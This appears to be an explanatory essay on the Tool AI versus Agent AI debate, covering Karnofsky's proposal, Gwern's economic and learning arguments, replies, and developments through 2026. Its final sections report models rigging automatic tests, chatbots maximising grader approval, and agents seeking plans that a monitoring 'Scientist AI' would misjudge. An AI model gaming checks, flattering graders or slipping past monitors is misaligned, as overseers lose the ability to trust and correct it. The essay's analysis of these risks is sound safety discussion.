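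The new algorithm has no practical use and is an extreme case of Gwern's point about constant factors. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best theoretical bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Existing solvers lack a comparable guarantee but handle many real problems well, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that the new method will never beat them.

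P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, remains open. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Such limits on computation apply to AI as well, but Myhrvold expected the work of finding these results to keep people employed. In March 2025, he still thought human-level AI needed at least one "miracle", the ability to invent an abstract concept and reason about it (Cosmic Log, *Prediction*, 2025).

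Whether AI speeds up AI research is a more direct test of Naam's model. The LessWrong post *The AI explosion might never happen* describes two possible outcomes when better software helps write better software. If the returns to research are above a threshold, each doubling comes faster than the last, and if they are below it, each comes more slowly.

The evidence from 2026 conflicts. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It credited an unusually good model to organisational investment and more computing power, and Naam's chart leaves out growth in the computing budget. But in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International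 reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Even a clear speed-up would not show that Naam was wrong, since his model also has rapid early gains. Testing his model requires checking whether the gains shrink when the computing budget stays fixed.

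### Computers that nobody meant to build

Complexity theory is about how quickly a machine can solve a problem. If the only question is whether it can solve the problem at all, very simple systems are as capable as the best computers. Some people conclude that an AI could never have a thought beyond human reach, since people and AIs are both Turing-complete. Gwern replies that this equality assumes unlimited time and memory. An ant might come to understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks.

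In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, Gwern distinguishes systems that are surprisingly Turing-complete from those that are only accidentally so. Configuration files and text editors often become programmable by accident as people add features, and many video games include a scripting language, so Gwern leaves most of them out. The surprising cases include coloured tiles that must match their neighbours, the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and `mov`, an instruction on PC processors that only copies data.

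Copying is enough because a program can use a value as an address. To test whether two numbers *a* and *b* are equal, it writes 0 in memory cell *a*, writes 1 in memory cell *b*, and reads cell *a*. The result is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if not. The program can then use that result as an address to choose between two stored values, which works as an "if" statement. With a way to return to the start, it can repeat this for as long as necessary. Someone has built a version of *Doom* from `mov` instructions. It draws about one frame every seven hours, as a reader noted in the 2020 Hacker News thread on *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*.

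Readers disputed some entries in *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, including CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. CSS could run a program only if someone kept clicking the mouse. In the 2015 thread on the essay, one reader argued that CSS itself therefore always stops, and that far weaker languages can also describe a single step of such a program. Gwern answered that Alan Turing's original machine also relied on a person following instructions mechanically. According to a later addition, the Chrome browser apparently no longer needs the clicks.

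Gwern argues that an attacker who can smuggle in a program can calculate what to do next, while one who can only send bad data has to guess what will work. For example, attackers who targeted dissidents built a small computer out of the operations of an image-compression format.

Critics replied that a program able to compute anything still cannot open a file or reach the internet unless the surrounding system allows it. One of them, who had written a paper that Gwern cites, complained that people often confuse Turing-completeness with the ability to force a machine into forbidden states. The attack on dissidents fits this objection, because it also needed a memory bug. Another reader defended Gwern's concern, arguing that the program under attack often already has access to private data and the internet. Turing-completeness makes an existing weakness easier to exploit, but it is not itself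 a weakness.

The essay mentions AI only in passing. Gwern writes that our surprise at these examples shows a lack of imagination about computers, computer security and AI.

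## Would AI that only gives advice be a safe and lasting alternative to AI that acts?

### Karnofsky's proposal

If mathematical limits do not keep AI weak, people might still keep it harmless by letting it give advice but not act. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay posted to LessWrong on 11 May 2012 that explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, the research group that later became MIRI. The institute hoped to work out a goal that a superintelligent machine could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought such a machine was more than 90% likely to cause disaster, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the theory behind it, so he preferred a machine with no goal to pursue.

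His proposal divides an AI's work into two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. Either show that action to the user, with its likely results and some alternatives, or carry it out.

Google Maps stops at showing the route, so it has no reason to trick a driver into taking it. Programmers who can separate the two steps can simply leave out the instruction to execute. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run this way, and that tools should therefore be the "default picture" of advanced AI. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had discussed an earlier form of the idea. (Jaan Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype.)

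Karnofsky also answered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He wrote that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the way to stop them was through security measures. He did not deny that people would be tempted, and Gwern's essay is largely about how strong that temptation would be.

### Is advice safe?

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he argued that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. Explaining a plan to the user is one of the hard parts. If a tool prints a DNA sequence and states that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval, since a car's computer adjusts the fuel mix without the driver's approval.

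Gwern also says that people stop checking advice once they trust it, as drivers do with satellite navigation. Gwern later added that the people rating GPT-3's and GPT-4's answers were easily fooled by fluent but wrong text.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* questions whether even Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase usage and advertising income. Drivers follow the directions, which alters road traffic, and their phones report the result back to Google. Gwern calls this arrangement a "secret agent". A program that only gives advice can therefore change the world if enough people follow it. Much of the goal-seeking here is Google's, however, so the example is not evidence that route-planning software has aims of its own.

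Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, saw a danger in the advice itself. A good plan makes the best use of every available resource, including the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone else who could carry out the plan. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A shop owner who asks a language model how to answer customers more cheaply might get the honest advice to connect the model to the shop's inbox.

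The shop owner can refuse, but Armstrong pointed out that a complicated plan might create an agent as an unnoticed side effect. One reader objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would stop. It would, but that instruction doesn't limit what the plan contains. Armstrong considered his own argument fairly weak and left open how far it applies outside toy examples. Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That problem can arise without a superintelligent planner, and it leads to Gwern's economic argument.

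### The cost of keeping a person in charge

Gwern expects people to prefer an AI that does the whole job, unless it is considerably worse, because they usually ask for advice in order to get something done, such as reaching a destination or making money on shares. This preference should grow stronger as AI improves because, by *Amdahl's law*, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time.

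If a human check takes half the time, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes. If the check takes a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times. Dropping the check is a different matter. When it takes a tenth of the time, dropping it makes the process only 1.11 times as fast, which may not be worth the risk. But that gain grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk needs one minute to approve it:

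| Speed of the AI | Total time | Share taken by the clerk | Speed-up from dropping the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 minutes | 10% | 1.11 times |
| 10 times faster | 1 minute 54 seconds | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 65 seconds | 92% | 12 times |

These figures describe the delay on one claim. An insurer could hire more clerks to work in parallel, or have them check only a sample, and the cost of oversight would then be mostly wages. Delay matters most where rivals compete on speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would always be beaten by faster rivals. Faulty software lost Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm, about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes in August 2012, but its competitors kept trading automatically.

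Human checks can also make the results worse. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left most of the play to the programs, but still helped by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings in advance.

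Chess is an unusually favorable example for Gwern's argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor or a judge also has to decide which outcome is best, and a better search program doesn't settle that. Gwern's other example, that human error causes most airline accidents, is weaker. Pilots take over when the autopilot can't handle the conditions, so they will be at the controls in many accidents even if they prevent far more.

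### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

Gwern considers the second argument more important. An AI that can choose what to do should also become better at prediction, because choices help at every stage of learning:

| Stage | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of the input to use, and how long to keep computing | A translation program looks again at the important words |
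| In training | Which examples to study, and how much to adjust after each error | A network practises more on hard examples |
| In selecting data | Which new data to request | A classifier that has 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat asks for more cats |
| In designing the network | The number of layers, their sizes and other settings | One network designs another |
| In the outside world | Which actions to try | A robot arm improves on its best attempt at gripping an object |

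Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a dial is above some unknown point between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to locate that point to within 0.001. A thousand random settings lie about 0.001 apart on average, so testing at random takes about a thousand tests. But the engineer could instead test 0.5, discard the half that can't contain the point, and repeat with the middle of what remains. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024, just under 0.001. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) chosen ones.

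Real problems are messier, and if the alarm fails once, the search may continue in the wrong half. The method also doesn't require an Agent AI. A program could print "try 0.5 next" and leave the engineer to turn the dial, which is how Karnofsky said a tool should handle gaps in its data. The drawback is again delay, because each of the ten chosen tests has to wait for the one before, while the thousand random tests can all run at once. A slow engineer would therefore hold up the search ten times.

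The same objection applies to most of the table. For example, a classifier that chooses which part of a photo to examine still only returns a label. One LessWrong reader, who worked in high-frequency trading, accepted that AIs would take many actions but thought that picking training examples was "very far from fully autonomous".

The case for learning by acting is strongest for tasks in the outside world. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. The arm has to try something, see what happens and try again. An AI that learned by acting can still be used as a tool, however. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, but its owners could use it only to suggest moves to a human player.

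Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can do.

This is correct for the best possible systems, but training rarely finds them. A driver who may use any road has a best route at least as short as that of a driver who must stay on the motorway, but may still get lost. Gwern grants that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that training it can take much more computing power. The proof also doesn't cover safety. If "better" means only that the system scores higher on its task, a better agent could do more harm in achieving that score.

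### Replies from people who accept some agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, including services that develop new ones. Together they could do any task, without one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Gwern's page lists the report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically, despite the benefits of agency. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* accepts that advanced AI need not be agentic on this model, but notes that there may still be pressures towards agency. Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that its importance is "assumed, not debated".

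In May 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern's argument about intelligence. He agreed that people would build agents and find them useful, but thought that most of an agent's intelligence would come from a model trained to predict static data. He compared that model, which accounted for perhaps 99.9% of the computing power, to a forklift that did the heavy lifting. A little further training turned the model into a chatbot or a trading agent. Models learn efficiently from prediction because they get feedback on every word of a text, while an agent that works for an hour and then receives one score gets far less.

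The high-frequency trader thought there were many options between an AI that only gives advice and one that pursues an open-ended goal. Trading programs, for example, act without approval, but their owners tightly restrict what they can do. Another reader doubted that anyone could write such clear limits for an AI that managed people.

Gwern answered critics who saw little agency in language models by arguing that the models learn to imitate agents, because they learn from text written by people who were pursuing goals. Within weeks of GPT-3's appearance in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. One critic replied that the models still showed no desire to change the world, since they answered and then stopped. Gwern was using "agency" to mean the ability to plan and act, which the models clearly had to some degree, while the critic meant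 lasting aims, which matter more to the fear that an AI will resist its owners.

In *Agency*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), who later founded the AI Futures Project, credits the essay with inspiring his views more than anything else had. He went further than Gwern, predicting that human-level agents would beat teams of people and tools in every important competition. Karnofsky had once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, gave up that explanation after getting to know the field better.

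### What happened

For several years, the evidence favoured Barak's side of the argument about intelligence. GPT-3 and its immediate successors gained most of their abilities by predicting text that people had written. Automated design has also been slower to arrive than Gwern's sources hoped. A later addition to the essay quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who suspected in January 2019 that automated search would entirely replace the field's hand-made tricks within ten years. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, by hand in 2017, and it remains the standard starting point.

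In 2023, a reader of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* gave Karnofsky credit for more or less foreseeing such models, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning them into agents as fast as they could. That has continued, and laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks with checkable results. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has grown from seconds for GPT-3 to hours for recent models.

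Laboratories also use agents for much more than advice. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while people direct and review it. If agents take over the design of new models, Gwern's prediction about automated design could still come true, with AI doing a researcher's job instead of running a specialised search.

Self-driving cars are a good test because Karnofsky's main example of AI that only gives advice was a map. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its own safety analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred its cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

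Far more people still drive themselves with a map on their phone than ride in self-driving cars. Gwern allowed for this, writing that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. That makes the forecast hard to refute, since any delay can be attributed to such obstacles. But the trend since 2023 fits Gwern's economic argument much better than Karnofsky's picture of advice-only AI as the default.

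### Does training an AI to act make it more dangerous?

Agents have avoided at least one of the dangers people expected. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recalled an old thought experiment in which a robot told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure it succeeds. Language models, which learned from human writing, generally understand that nobody wants this.

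Reinforcement learning may bring back a related problem, because it can teach a model to pursue its score at the expense of what people want from it. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes automatic tests sometimes learns to rig the tests instead of fixing the program. Cheating on a test does not show that a model has lasting aims, but *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

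Score-seeking is also a problem for Tool AI. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning may learn to maximise its grader's approval, even if it only answers questions. That would undermine Karnofsky's reason for trusting tools, which was that they had no quantity to maximise and so no reason to mislead anyone. Preventing the chatbot from acting limits the direct damage it can do but does not make its answers honest.

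Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has therefore proposed changing how the AI learns as well as what people let it do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities, so that the system would not present a guess as a fact.

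Part of the plan deals with agents that other people will build. A Scientist AI could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This would avoid much of the delay that Gwern thought would drive people out of the process. In the insurance example, once the AI works 100 times faster than at first, a clerk's one-minute check makes each claim take 12 times as long. An automatic check that took one second would add less than a fifth to the AI's time, so the insurer would have little reason to remove it.

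The check would be only as good as the Scientist AI's estimates of harm. If Gwern is right that acting makes an AI more intelligent, the Scientist AI would have to judge plans made by agents that understood the world better than it did. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but an agent determined to get its plans approved would look for ones that the Scientist AI misjudged.
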